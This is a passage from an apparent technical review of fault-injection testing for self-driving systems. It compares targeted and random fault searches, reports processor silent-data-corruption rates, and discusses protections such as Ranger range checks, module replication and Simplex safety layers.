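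Bires and colleagues use a related method, stratified sampling, inside neural networks. For each layer and bit position, their tool TreeFI divides the stored values into intervals in which a flip changes the value by a similar amount. It never needed more than about 15 intervals. The number of injections in interval k is proportional to

Wₖ × √(rₖ(1 − rₖ))

where Wₖ is the share of values in the interval and rₖ is a risk score between 0 and 1. The second factor is largest when rₖ is 0.5, where the outcome of a flip is hardest to predict. If one interval holds 90% of the values with a risk of 0.01 and another holds 10% with a risk of 0.5, the smaller interval gets 36% of the injections.

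TreeFI calculates the risk score from the change in the stored value alone, without running the network. A poor score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it if every interval gets some injections and the final calculation weights each interval by its true share. Bires and colleagues checked their estimates for a small image classifier against an exhaustive campaign on 5,000 images and found them more accurate than those of the earlier sampling method.

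*ISimDL* (Colucci, Steininger and Shafique, 2023) uses importance sampling to find critical faults rather than to estimate how often they occur. It calculates how strongly each weight, neuron output and bit affects the network's result, and samples the influential ones more often. In image classifiers, up to 60% of its first 100 or so faults were critical, as much as 15 times the share under uniform sampling. It would never sample a bit whose calculated influence is zero, but users can add some uniform sampling to cover such bits.

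Colucci and colleagues describe earlier methods, including BinFI, as about 80% precise and covering only about 20% of the fault space, but Chen and colleagues measured BinFI's precision at above 99% in their main tests. The 20% may be the share of bits that BinFI tests, but BinFI also classifies the bits it doesn't test.

Estimating how often hazards occur in the real world requires p(f), the probability of each fault. For bit flips, testers can start by assuming that every bit is equally likely to flip. They have no comparable assumption for false module outputs, such as a pedestrian who disappears from the tracker's data for one frame. The 0.16% hazard rate in the Apollo drives therefore applies only to DriveFI's list of faults and doesn't estimate the chance of a hazard on the road.

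### What a fair test would require

A fair comparison would draw both methods' faults from the same set and inject them in the same traffic. In the openpilot experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the sets differed because only the targeted search could flip exponent bits.

Both methods should also get the same computing time, including any training and tuning. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) is a good example, although it searches for dangerous traffic instead of faults. It gave each method two 10-hour runs on each of four scenario types. In one scenario type, random testing scored higher on the study's measure of test coverage but found only 7 violations, compared with 110 for the targeted search. However, two runs per scenario type are too few to measure how much the results vary by chance.

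Results can also change when a study is independently repeated. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) rebuilt a tool that searches for failures in decision-making software. The original evaluation had found that steering the search towards new situations helped, but the rebuilt tool found more faults without this guidance.

The comparison should count near-identical faults only once, for example by grouping hazards that involve the same module and the same moment of the drive. It should also include a simple rule, such as injecting faults wherever the safety potential is smallest.

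The hardest part of the comparison is measuring how many dangerous faults a search misses. DriveFI rejected almost 295,000 faults. To show by random sampling that it missed no more than 46 dangerous ones (a tenth of the number it found), engineers would need to run about 19,000 trials, or 120 days of simulation, and find no dangerous faults. Testing every fault in a short stretch of driving would take less time. Ten seconds around a pedestrian crossing contain 75 scenes and 3,075 possible faults. If the simulator could start just before the crossing and finish each trial in a minute, the test would take about 51 hours.

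The table below compares the published campaigns. The two rows on reinforcement learning refer to the cruise-control agent by Moradi and colleagues and the later comparison of five learning algorithms.

| Campaign | Same faults and traffic | Equal effort | Repeats | Similar faults counted once | Missed faults measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveFI | Only in part of the random runs | No | One search | No, but grouped by scene | No |
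| Cruise-control agent | Nearly; the agent could vary its false value during a drive | Same number of simulations, but design time left out | Random injection twice | No | No |
| Five learning algorithms | Yes | Not for the tuned agents | Three | No | No |
| DELFASE | Yes | Yes, including training | Apparently one per mode | No | No |
| FADE | Yes | Same number of faults tried | Ten | Only by fault type and scenario | No |
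| BinFI | Yes | Same number of tests | Ten images per network | Yes, each bit once | Yes, by testing every bit |

The evidence for targeted search is strongest for BinFI, but it covers only a network's output on single images. DELFASE comes close to a fair test of computing time, but only on a small cruise-control model with three fault parameters. Among the tests of full driving stacks, Tian and colleagues made the fairest comparison with FADE, although their threshold for calling a fault dangerous probably favoured the genetic search. DriveFI almost certainly beats random injection at listing many dangerous faults in a drive, since its advantage is still about 45-fold under the least favourable assumptions about training. Its speed advantage in finding separate weaknesses is much less certain and could be as little as threefold.

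## Do faults found in simulation occur and matter in real vehicles?

A hazard confirmed in simulation shows that a false value or a damaged sensor makes the simulated car unsafe. For the same hazard to occur on the road, a real fault must produce that value, the car's checks must miss it, and the real car must respond as the simulated one did. Tian and colleagues tested this directly for sensor faults by reproducing about 75% of a selection of FADE's violations on a small vehicle. The evidence on computing faults is less direct, and much of it comes from data centres.

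### Can a real fault produce the injected value?

In DriveFI's highway example, the injector raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6. If the stack stores the command as a 32-bit floating-point number, no single bit flip can do this:

| Bit flipped | 0.2 becomes |
|---|---|
| Sign bit | −0.2 |
| Highest exponent bit | 6.8 × 10³⁷ |
| Second-lowest exponent bit | 0.8 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.4 |
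| Any other exponent bit | 0.0125 or less |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.14 |
| Any other mantissa bit | 0.19 to 0.23 |

A single bit flip can produce many of the false values that DriveFI injects. Software that limits the throttle to between 0 and 1 would turn a corrupted value of 6.8 × 10³⁷ into 1.0, the maximum-throttle fault on DriveFI's list. Flipping the lowest exponent bit doubles or halves a number, as DriveFI does with speeds and positions. But real hardware faults may rarely produce these values.

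In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in the logic gates of an NVIDIA data-centre graphics processor by holding one point in the circuit at 0 or 1. They ran small programs that add or multiply numbers and compared the results with a fault-free run. Of about 600 million corrupted values, 50.7% had become zero and 1% had become infinite or "not a number". The remaining 48.3% looked like ordinary numbers. Fewer than 40% of these had only one flipped bit, and the highest bits flipped least often.

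The zeros are some evidence that faults such as "no braking" are realistic, but they partly result from the experiment's design. The output memory started at zero, so a defect that stopped a calculation left a zero there. A driving stack that reuses its memory might keep the previous frame's value instead, which would usually do less harm.

The results also make BinFI's map of critical bits harder to interpret. The high bits, where flips are dangerous, seem to flip less often than the others, at least when the defect is in the processor's logic. But one defect can corrupt many values at once, while BinFI tests one bit of one value at a time.

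Errors from real faulty processors are often small. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in Processors for Mitigating its Effects*, studied more than a million processors at Alibaba Cloud and analysed the wrong results from the faulty ones. Half of the errors in 32-bit floating-point numbers changed the value by less than 2.7%, and 97.5% of those in 64-bit numbers changed it by less than 0.01%. For an obstacle 60 metres away, 2.7% is 1.6 metres and 0.01% is 6 millimetres. Errors in integers were larger, with more than a third of those in 32-bit integers changing the value by over 100%. If a stack stores object classes as integers, a faulty processor is more likely to misclassify a pedestrian as a vehicle than to double the pedestrian's distance.

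Neutrons can cause larger errors than single bit flips do. In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) put graphics processors in neutron beams while they ran object detectors, then tried to reproduce the errors in software. Single bit flips caused too few critical errors to match the beam results. Critical errors were those that changed which objects the network detected or how it classified them. A mixture of bit flips, random values and faults that affected 32 parallel calculations at once came close to the beam results. With 32-bit numbers, this mixture caused 8.66 times as many critical errors as single flips did, and with 16-bit numbers, it caused 3.53 times as many.

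A single neutron can have wide effects because it may hit circuitry that many calculations share, such as the scheduler. DriveFI flipped only one or two bits in the result of one instruction, so its 2,400 harmless runs may understate the danger from neutrons. How much they understate it is unclear, because the beam experiments tested detectors on still images, without the tracking and sensor fusion that might have masked the errors.

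These measurements cover only hardware. Jha and colleagues also use false module outputs to represent software bugs, which can produce almost any value. They give no data on how often bugs in driving software set an output to its maximum or make an obstacle disappear.

### How often do processors corrupt data?

Wang and colleagues found that 3.61 in 10,000 processors silently corrupted data. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports a figure of about 10 in 10,000 in Google's data centres. The faulty chips had manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, and some began to fail only after months or years of use. The true numbers are probably higher. Semiconductor Engineering's *Detecting Defect-Induced Silent Data Corruptions in CPUs* (2026) reports that ITHICA's new checks found 39% more defective servers than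 the checks already built into the same test programs.

These figures count defective chips, but the number of errors those chips produce also matters. In *Veritas*, Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues (2025) noted that no public data existed on how often programs in large data centres were corrupted. Mitra and colleagues have since filled part of this gap. In their tests, defective processors produced a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours, or about one every 1,200 hours.

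If cars had the same rates, about 100 cars in a fleet of 100,000 would have a defective processor, assuming one processor per car. If each car were driven 500 hours a year, those 100 cars would produce about 41 wrong outputs a year in total. About 1% of the scenes in DriveFI's Apollo drives were critical, so if the errors came at random moments and lasted one frame, fewer than one a year would fall in a critical scene. To cause a hazard, that error would also have to corrupt the right variable in the right way.

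However, errors from a defective chip don't come at random. Their rate depends on how heavily a program uses the defective part. When Wang and colleagues reran the tests that had exposed each defect, the rate ranged from one error in 100 minutes to hundreds a minute. A driving stack repeats the same calculations many times a second, so a defect might never matter in one car and cause constant errors in another. Constant errors resemble a permanent fault more than DriveFI's single-frame faults. In the earlier tests of a three-camera agent, permanent faults caused more accidents than transient ones.

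Heat can also raise the error rate. In 6 of the 27 processors that Wang and colleagues examined, errors became exponentially more frequent as the temperature rose. One processor failed a particular test only above 59°C, which is within its normal operating range. A car's computer is exposed to summer heat without the carefully controlled cooling of a data centre. But car manufacturers may test their chips more strictly than data centres do, so the error rate in cars could be higher or lower than in data centres.

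Radiation causes errors even in chips without defects. Mitra and colleagues say that defective chips have much higher error rates than radiation causes, but radiation affects every car, not just one in a thousand. The neutron-beam study could have given an absolute error rate for object detectors, but the researchers published only relative rates to protect business information.

### Would the car's own checks catch the fault?

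A production car may have checks that the experiments left out. The simplest is a range check, which rejects impossible values, but it would not stop a maximum-throttle command because a throttle value of 1.0 is permitted. A check for infinite and "not a number" values would also miss most hardware errors, since such values made up only 1% of the corrupted values in the NVIDIA study.

Comparing a value with the previous one is more effective. If an obstacle's distance jumps from 60 to 120 metres between two frames at 7.5 frames a second, the obstacle would have to be moving away at 450 m/s. If the car's measured speed halves from 33.5 m/s in the same time, the car would have to be braking at about 13 times the acceleration of gravity. A simple plausibility check could reject both readings, so some of DriveFI's doubled and halved values might be harmless in a car with such a check.

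Such a check is less useful for commands, because an emergency stop requires a sudden change in braking. It also cannot detect that a pedestrian is missing if the pedestrian has only just come into view. Faults of that kind were among the most dangerous that DriveFI found in Apollo.

Error-correcting memory offers limited protection. In the beam tests of an early version of the YOLO object detector, 8% of silent errors were critical with error correction off and 61% with it on. For another detector, Faster R-CNN, the share rose from 5% to 25%. The shares rose because error correction mainly removed memory errors that the networks would have tolerated anyway, not because it created new critical errors. Errors from the scheduler and arithmetic units remained. If an arithmetic unit produces a wrong result, the processor calculates the check bits from that result, so the two match and the memory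 detects no error.

A second computer can catch such errors by repeating the calculation and comparing the results. Wang and colleagues consider this effective but too expensive for most data-centre programs. A self-driving car might justify the cost. The copies should preferably run on separate chips, because the defect affected every core in about half of the faulty processors. Even on one chip, a comparison would catch many errors, since the cores often failed at very different rates. Comparing results would not catch a software bug that both copies share or a false reading from a sensor they share.

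A backup computer also has to take over when the main computer crashes. In the beam tests, crashes and hangs were more common than silent errors in every configuration, and in DriveFI's processor tests they were more common than corrupted commands. Jha and colleagues did not test whether a car would stay safe during the takeover, and a car moving at 33.5 m/s travels almost 17 metres in half a second.

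### Testing with the real computer

NVIDIA designed DriveAV for a vehicle computer with two main chips and two additional graphics processors, but Jha and colleagues ran it on a development machine and ran Apollo on a workstation. Driving software can behave differently on an embedded computer, where a heavy workload may delay an otherwise correct command.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing addresses this problem. The driving stack runs on the embedded computer, while another machine simulates the road. The simulator sends camera images to the stack and receives throttle, brake and steering commands. It then moves the simulated car and produces the next images. The simulated world keeps moving while the stack calculates, so a late command takes effect after the situation has changed.

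In *ADDT*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind, the Autonomous Driving Digital Twin. A workstation runs the CARLA simulator and connects by Ethernet to an NVIDIA Jetson Xavier, an embedded computer that runs a camera-based layered stack. The stack processes images 10 times a second and sends commands 100 times a second. A separate commercial program models the car's suspension, tyre forces and actuator delays, which DriveFI's equations of motion leave out.

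#### How realistic is the timing?

Yu and colleagues compared the stack's delays on simulated images with its delays on nuScenes, a set of recordings from real drives. The two distributions were close, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.1 (identical distributions score 0). When the researchers then added more traffic to the simulation, the delay consistently exceeded 100 milliseconds, their limit for a safe response, in frames with more than 40 objects.

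The recordings had too few crowded scenes to check this last result, so the agreement is best established for light traffic, where the delays were short, and not for the heavy traffic in which the stack missed its limit. The comparison also covers only computing time. Recorded images don't change in response to the stack's commands, so they can't be used to check whether the simulated car brakes and steers like a real one. Yu and colleagues list closer integration with physical tests as future work.

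#### Sensor faults

The digital twin can drop camera frames or change the direction in which a camera points. The 55% success rate that Yuan and Kurdahi's later paper gives for overtaking with 10% of frames missing comes from this system. A drive failed if the car left its lane or hit another vehicle. With 2% of frames missing, overtaking succeeded in only 87.5% of drives, while following another vehicle succeeded in 99.6%.

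At 10 frames a second, a 10% drop rate means losing one frame a second on average, which would be a serious camera or communication fault. Yu and colleagues show how much frame loss the stack can tolerate, but do not report how often such faults happen in real cars.

In the digital twin experiments, turning the camera by 2 to 10 degrees increased the errors in the positions of detected objects, especially distant ones. The shift grows with distance, so a 5-degree error shifts the detected position of an object 50 metres away by about 4.4 metres, more than the width of a typical lane. In the FADE experiments, by contrast, tilting the camera rarely mattered because Apollo could rely on LiDAR. The digital twin's stack had no LiDAR, and its tilt test measured perception errors but not whether the car crashed.

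#### Processor faults

Yu and colleagues also flipped bits in registers while the stack was driving. In one example, the flips made the perception module miss the vehicle ahead in several frames. The planner treated the space as free, and the car crashed while overtaking. A low-level fault can therefore produce the same false output that DriveFI creates by deleting the obstacle, but one example is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

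Faults in the control software did the most damage. In sharp turns, one flip reduced the success rate to 90.7%, and five reduced it to 66.9%. If the five flips had acted independently, each with the failure rate of a single flip, 61% of drives would have succeeded, so the faults do not seem to have made each other worse.

Yu and colleagues found a 9% failure rate after one bit flip, but Jha and colleagues found no hazards in 2,400 processor tests with DriveFI. The difference is probably due to where the faults were and what the car was doing. Yu and colleagues put the fault in the control software during a sharp turn, while DriveFI injected faults into instructions chosen at random from all those on the graphics processor during freeway drives. Control software often runs on the main processor, which DriveFI's bit flips did not reach. A stack that tolerates random graphics-processor faults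 may therefore still be vulnerable to faults in its control code.

Real hardware makes the timing more realistic, but not the injected faults. The digital twin uses two software tools, LLFI and NVBitFI, to change register values as the program runs, so the faults do not come from neutrons or worn circuits. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues used a modified version of NVBitFI because its standard bit flips did not match their beam results.

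### What FaultGene adds

FaultGene, from October 2026, uses a language model to write tests for the same digital twin. It does not search for the worst fault, so if engineers ask for a mild fault at a harmless moment, a correct program tests that fault at that moment.

On the 200 test combinations of scenario and fault, training helped with both types of stack:

| | Layered stack, before training | Layered stack, after training | End-to-end network, before training | End-to-end network, after training |
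|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that compiled | 68% | 96% | 71% | 94% |
| Compiled programs that ran to completion | 81% | 93% | 74% | 90% |
| All programs that ran to completion | 55% | 89% | 53% | 85% |

The last row is the product of the two above it. After training, between a ninth and a sixth of the programs still failed. The 200 test combinations did not appear in training, but they could pair a scenario and a fault that had each appeared there separately, so the results do not show that the model can handle a new kind of fault.

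A program can also run to completion without testing the right thing. Yuan and Kurdahi used a second model, which interprets video, to compare the drives with hand-written tests. The average agreement rose from 0.45 to 0.89 for the layered stack. Some improvement was to be expected because the same video model had helped select and correct the training examples.

They then compared the share of successful drives in hand-written and generated tests with missing camera frames:

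| Stack and manoeuvre | 2% missing, hand-written | 2% missing, generated | 10% missing, hand-written | 10% missing, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered, following | 99.6% | 96.1% | 94.2% | 92.4% |
| Layered, sharp turn | 99.6% | 98.6% | 88.8% | 86.2% |
| Layered, overtaking | 87.5% | 85.3% | 54.6% | 62.3% |
| End-to-end, lane following | 100% | 99.4% | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| End-to-end, sharp turn | 98.4% | 98.1% | 84.6% | 82.6% |

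The generated tests correctly identify overtaking as the most sensitive manoeuvre, but they understate its failure rate at 10%. An engineer could not rely on them alone to determine whether a car meets a fixed limit.

For processor faults in the layered stack, the generated and hand-written tests produced the same ranking of modules, with control faults the most harmful. Yuan and Kurdahi aimed to match this pattern, not the exact success rates. The agreement shows that FaultGene can replace some manual work, but it is not independent evidence that the faults are realistic, because both sets of tests use the same simulator, embedded computers and injection tools.

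The training process can also move other vehicles or adjust the timing of their manoeuvres to make a test work, so a failed drive could be partly due to harder traffic. Running each generated scenario without the fault, as FADE does, would separate the effect of the fault from that of the traffic, but Yuan and Kurdahi report no such runs.

### Do the findings apply to newer driving systems?

Some of DriveFI's findings depend more on physics than on software design. A car with only 2 metres to spare is vulnerable to a wrong command whether the command comes from Apollo 3.0 or a single neural network. Errors late in the pipeline also tended to do more damage in the digital twin's stack, whose perception network dates from 2023. Any system that ends with a conventional controller is likely to share this weakness.

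DriveFI's ranking of modules is harder to transfer to end-to-end networks, which may have no separate obstacle class or lane type to corrupt. Engineers would have to look for dangerous faults in the network's weights and intermediate values instead. Zhao and colleagues did this in a 2026 study that included a recent version of openpilot, and the weight flips they selected still caused collisions. Their study is better evidence about current systems than retesting an old module list would be, although it covers only one driver-assistance system.

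FaultGene's end-to-end results are less informative. The network it tested, PilotNet, only keeps a car in its lane, and the tests included no processor faults or overtaking, so they provide little evidence about a large network that plans a route through traffic.

Larger networks may have more hardware errors because they do more calculations. In the beam tests, Faster R-CNN had over 10 times as many silent errors as the early YOLO detector. About 25% of them were critical, compared with 61% for YOLO, so Faster R-CNN still had about four times as many critical errors. The same could be true of large driving networks, though differences in their design and chips make the size of the effect hard to predict.

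### What can crash and recall records show?

The crash counts that Yu and colleagues cite can't be used to estimate how many crashes were caused by computing faults, such as flipped bits. Neither count, as they report it, separates these faults from design flaws, driver inattention or other causes. One covers 3,979 incidents involving autonomous vehicles in the United States between 2019 and June 2024, 83 of them fatal. The other comes from a federal investigation of 956 crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, which found that the system contributed to at least 467.

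A silent fault is also hard to identify afterwards because it triggers no warning and, if transient, leaves no damage to the chip. A crash log with no error messages could therefore come from a healthy computer or one that had a silent error.

Even permanent defects are hard to confirm. Google returns fewer than 10% of the defective chips it detects to their manufacturers, choosing those that seem most worth studying. In 36% of these cases, the manufacturer could not reproduce the problem. A crash investigator would usually have only one computer, perhaps a damaged one, and might not know which calculation to repeat.

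Recall records are more likely to reveal faults that recur in many cars, such as a software bug or a bad batch of parts. They are unlikely to record a bit flip that happened once. A lack of recalls for silent data corruption would therefore be weak evidence that it is harmless.

Recordings of sensor data and module outputs would help more. An investigator could replay the sensor data through the same software on a healthy computer and compare the outputs with those recorded in the crash. If the original computer had missed a pedestrian that the healthy one detected, a hardware fault would be a plausible explanation. This comparison would require software that always gives the same output for the same data, and a recording that preserves the software's timing and internal state, since a delayed frame can also change what it detects.

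## What do engineers do with the faults they find?

Once a search confirms a dangerous fault, engineers can protect the value it corrupts, add a backup for the affected module, add a separate safety layer, or retrain the driving policy to handle the fault. Before choosing, they need to know which modules pass the error on.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

When engineers inject a fault, they know where the error began but not which later module should have stopped it. When a car fails on the road, they know neither. Wang, Zhou and colleagues developed a method for perception failures, such as missed or misclassified objects, in *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems* (2025). It works by substitution:

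1. A monitor compares each module's output with the true positions and classes of the objects, and marks the modules that disagree.
2. The tool replaces one suspect module's output with the correct one and reruns the scenario.
3. If the failure disappears, the cause lies in that module or in one that feeds it. If the failure remains, the tool looks elsewhere.

Where two branches of the perception system merge, the tool corrects the shorter branch first, which can rule out several modules in one rerun. It then splits the remaining chain in half and repeats the process.

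In one road test, a car running Autoware failed to detect a traffic cone 10 metres ahead. The LiDAR detector had missed the cone, and a later validation filter was also wrongly removing such objects. The cone appeared in the final output after the researchers corrected both modules.

The researchers also injected known faults into Autoware in simulation to check the tool's results. With one fault, the tool found 97.5% of the faulty modules and needed about one rerun, or 1.6 minutes. With two faults, it found 89.8% in an average of 3.9 minutes. The binary search from the 2024 study of driving violations found only 43% in the two-fault cases because it stops at the first cause.

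The method needs the correct output for every suspect module, which is available in a simulator but often missing from road recordings. It also assumes that each fault could cause the failure alone, so it may miss failures that require two faults at once. It covers only perception, although it can show that the fault lies elsewhere. When Autoware stopped at the foot of a ramp, Wang and colleagues ruled out object recognition and then found that the planner was reading unfiltered LiDAR points and treating the slope as an obstacle.

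### Protecting only the vulnerable parts

The simplest protection is to run every calculation twice and compare the results, but this adds delay or uses more power. Wan, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *VAP*, describe a vehicle that travels at 5.6 m/s, brakes at 4 m/s² and takes 164 milliseconds to turn sensor data into a command. It needs about 4.8 metres to stop. Running the whole software stack twice in sequence would add another 164 milliseconds, and so 0.9 metres to the stopping distance. A second computer would avoid the delay, but if it doubled the driving system's 175 watts, the vehicle's battery would last 6.3 hours instead of 7.7.

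Wan and colleagues propose matching the protection to each module's vulnerability, with hardware protection for planning and control and lower-overhead software checks for perception. In their Autoware tests, the three programs that turn a planned path into commands passed on 20.3%, 70.8% and 80.2% of injected errors. Each program runs in less than 0.1 milliseconds, compared with 42.2 milliseconds for the camera detector. Running all three programs three times and taking a majority vote would add less than 0.6 milliseconds, in which the vehicle travels about 3 millimetres.

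However, average error rates can hide rare but dangerous cases. Perception errors seldom reach the commands, but false obstacle classes after sensor fusion made up 15% of the critical faults that DriveFI predicted in Apollo. A targeted search can therefore identify perception outputs that need stronger protection than their average error rates suggest.

#### Range checks inside a neural network

Perception networks are too slow to run twice on one processor before the next image arrives. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, give the example of an object detector that takes 25.5 milliseconds per image when a new image arrives every 33 milliseconds. Any protection for this detector must therefore add less than 30% to its running time.

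The Ranger tool builds on BinFI's finding that dangerous bit flips are mostly those that make a value much larger. It runs the network on a fifth of its training data, records the largest value each activation layer produces, and caps the values at that limit during driving. The capped value is still wrong, but the error is small enough that the network can usually tolerate it.

Ranger also applies an activation layer's cap to a following step that only selects the largest of several values, because that step can't produce a number larger than its inputs. Suppose the layer never exceeds 10 and the selection step should output 2, but a bit flip changes that output to 1,026. If the next cap came several operations later and allowed values up to 1,000, the error would still be large. Ranger prevents this by limiting the selection step's output to 10.

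Chen and colleagues injected random single bit flips and counted how often the output was wrong:

| Network | Without Ranger | With Ranger |
|---|---|---|
| Comma.ai steering | 24.98% | 0.49% |
| DAVE steering | 20.42% | 7.35% |
| Six image classifiers (average) | 14.92% | 0.44% |

DAVE benefited less because its last step is an arctangent, which can turn a small remaining error into a large change in angle. Ranger increased the amount of arithmetic by 0.53% on average and the average running time from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds, without reducing any network's accuracy.

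Range checks suit the 32-bit fixed-point numbers in these tests because bit flips often produce huge values, but they can't detect a wrong value within the range. About half of the corrupted values in the NVIDIA processor simulations were zeros, which most range checks would accept, even though a defect that zeroes many values at once might be dangerous.

### Copying and restarting modules

In *Toward resilient autonomous driving*, Lucchetti, Graczyk and Völp (2023) added two kinds of backup to Apollo 6.0. They chose to replicate the control module because it uses only about 70 megabytes of memory. Three copies of the module each calculated steering, brake and throttle commands, and a small program called a voter passed on a command when at least two copies agreed within a 5-millisecond window.

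The researchers then made one copy faulty by adding random noise across the full range of each command. In a two-minute simulated drive through ten busy intersections, the car kept a stable path. The voter's output differed from a healthy copy's by less than 0.1%, and it skipped fewer than 0.05% of votes because of late replies. Voting added a delay of 2 milliseconds, during which a car at 120 km/h travels about 7 centimetres.

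With three copies, the two working ones can outvote a faulty one, and in general, tolerating f faulty copies takes 2f + 1 in total. This works only if the copies fail independently, but here they were identical and ran on one desktop computer. All three would also follow a wrong trajectory from the planner. The voter has no backup, and Lucchetti and colleagues assume it won't fail because it has fewer than 100 lines of code.

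Perception needs 6.7 gigabytes of graphics memory, so copying it takes far more computing resources. The researchers restarted it instead, which took 3.7 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 51 metres in that time. During the restart, they fed the stack Apollo's latest stored predictions of where each obstacle would be over the next 8 seconds.

On a quiet road, the car kept driving normally during the restart. When the researchers triggered the restart one second before a busy intersection, the stored predictions failed a reliability check, and the car stopped until perception was running again. This check is essential because the predictions can't include a pedestrian who first appears during the restart. The demonstration covered only a few simple situations, and the researchers triggered each restart themselves. The method can help after a software crash or hang, but not after silent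 data corruption.

### An independent safety layer

A safety layer doesn't need to know which fault caused a bad decision. In the Simplex design, a complex system drives while a simpler one, whose behaviour engineers can verify mathematically, monitors it and takes over if necessary. Perception Simplex applies this idea to missed obstacles. Its LiDAR algorithm looks for anything in the way without identifying it, much as a free-space detector does, and is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height y satisfies

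y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. For illustration, if k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres, the guarantee covers a 0.7-metre obstacle at up to 50 metres. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² and may have to wait half a second for the next LiDAR scan can then drive at up to about 22 m/s (78 km/h) and still stop in time.

The weakness of this design is that it brakes fully, and needlessly, for some obstacles outside the car's lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the safety layer use the driving network's lane detection. The safety layer then brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores those farther away.

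To inject faults, the researchers recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with a parked obstacle present. The car therefore drove as if it had never seen the obstacle, and all three designs received the same commands. Each design had ten runs per experiment in the CARLA simulator:

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle in lane | Collisions, obstacle beside lane | Routes completed, obstacle beside lane |
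|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving network alone | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Both safety layers prevented every collision, and the new one avoided most of the unnecessary stops. But it still slowed the car, which took about 15 seconds instead of 10.5 to complete the route. When the obstacle was in the lane, no car completed the route, partly because each run ended once the car had stopped. In an experiment in another simulator, the safety layer sent the obstacle's position back to a planner, which found a way around it in 29 of 39 runs.

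Ten runs without a collision are weak evidence by themselves, so the case for the design rests mainly on its mathematical guarantee. That guarantee assumes stationary obstacles, working sensors and correct lane detection. If lane and obstacle detection both fail, the probability of a system failure is

P = f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

where f₁ is the probability that a lane error causes a failure by itself, f₂ is the probability that a missed obstacle causes one if nothing intervenes, and f₃ is the probability that the lane error misleads the safety layer. With illustrative values of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5, P is about 62%, compared with 30% for Perception Simplex and 93% with no safety layer. Using lane information therefore reduces needless braking at the price of weaker protection when both functions fail.

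Bansal and colleagues treat lane and obstacle detection as independent, but in their experiments a single neural network did both. A hardware fault in a shared part of the network could therefore corrupt both. The replayed commands couldn't test this because they left lane detection intact.

A safety layer catches only the kinds of failure it checks for. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, layers that checked only for collisions and similar dangers detected none of the false high-level commands, such as one to skip a checkpoint. A monitor that also checked whether the car could still complete its mission raised the success rate from 44% to 73%. However, with the researchers' preferred look-ahead setting, it also rejected 8% of acceptable commands in fault-free drives.

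### Training against an injector

Engineers can expose a learned driving policy to faults during training. In the highway-merging study, Shi and colleagues also trained their fault injector together with the vehicles' policy, so that the policy learned to drive despite the injector's most disruptive errors.

The full version of the policy also has a recurrent network, which uses earlier observations to estimate whether each new one is faulty and what the true value should be. It detected 95.8% of faulty observations and reduced the average position error from 9.10 to 3.36 metres. In one example, it detected a sudden 6-metre jump at once. In another, the error grew by 1 metre per time step, and the network detected it three steps later, when the error had reached 4 metres.

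To see whether learned faults make better training material than random ones, one can compare how the trained policies fare against a new injector, trained specifically to exploit each finished policy:

| Policy | Collisions after random-fault training | Reward after random-fault training | Collisions after learned-fault training | Reward after learned-fault training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.4% | −4.91 | 21.6% | −5.21 |
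| Modified training, no memory | 10.6% | −5.56 | 15.2% | −2.32 |
| Modified training with memory | 13.3% | −5.72 | 10.1% | −1.63 |

Training on learned faults reduced collisions only for the policy with memory. For the standard policy, collisions and reward both got slightly worse. Learned faults therefore seem useful only if the policy can recognise a false observation. The gain in reward, which also reflects delays, is clearer than the gain in safety. The comparison favours learned faults, because their results come from the best of six training runs, while the random-fault results appear to be averages.

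### Retesting with a different search

Fixing every fault that one search found may leave others untouched. Worse, a policy trained against an injector may learn to handle that injector's habits rather than faults in general. Shi and colleagues tested their best policy with memory against several sources of faults:

| Faults in the test | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| From the injector used in training | 6.8% |
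| From a new injector trained against the finished policy | 10.1% |
| Random | 10.4% |

Engineers who retested with only the original injector would have measured a collision rate about a third too low. Even random fault injection, which requires no training, exposed the difference.

A second search is most informative if it relies on different assumptions from the first. For example, an injector that learns from whole drives could find slow-building faults that DriveFI's one-step prediction misses.

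The overlap between two searches also gives a rough estimate of what both have missed. If they find n₁ and n₂ distinct faults and have m in common, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

Ecologists use the same formula to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. Suppose one search finds 40 weaknesses, another finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 60. The searches have found 50 between them, so about 10 remain. The true number is probably higher, since both searches tend to find the easiest faults, and neither can find a fault that its fault model excludes.

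Some protections depend less on having a complete list of faults. Ranger caps any excessive value in the layers it covers, regardless of which bit flipped, and a Simplex layer brakes for a missed obstacle regardless of why it was missed. Engineers still need to retest because the protection itself can fail or cause needless stops.

### What the safety standards ask for

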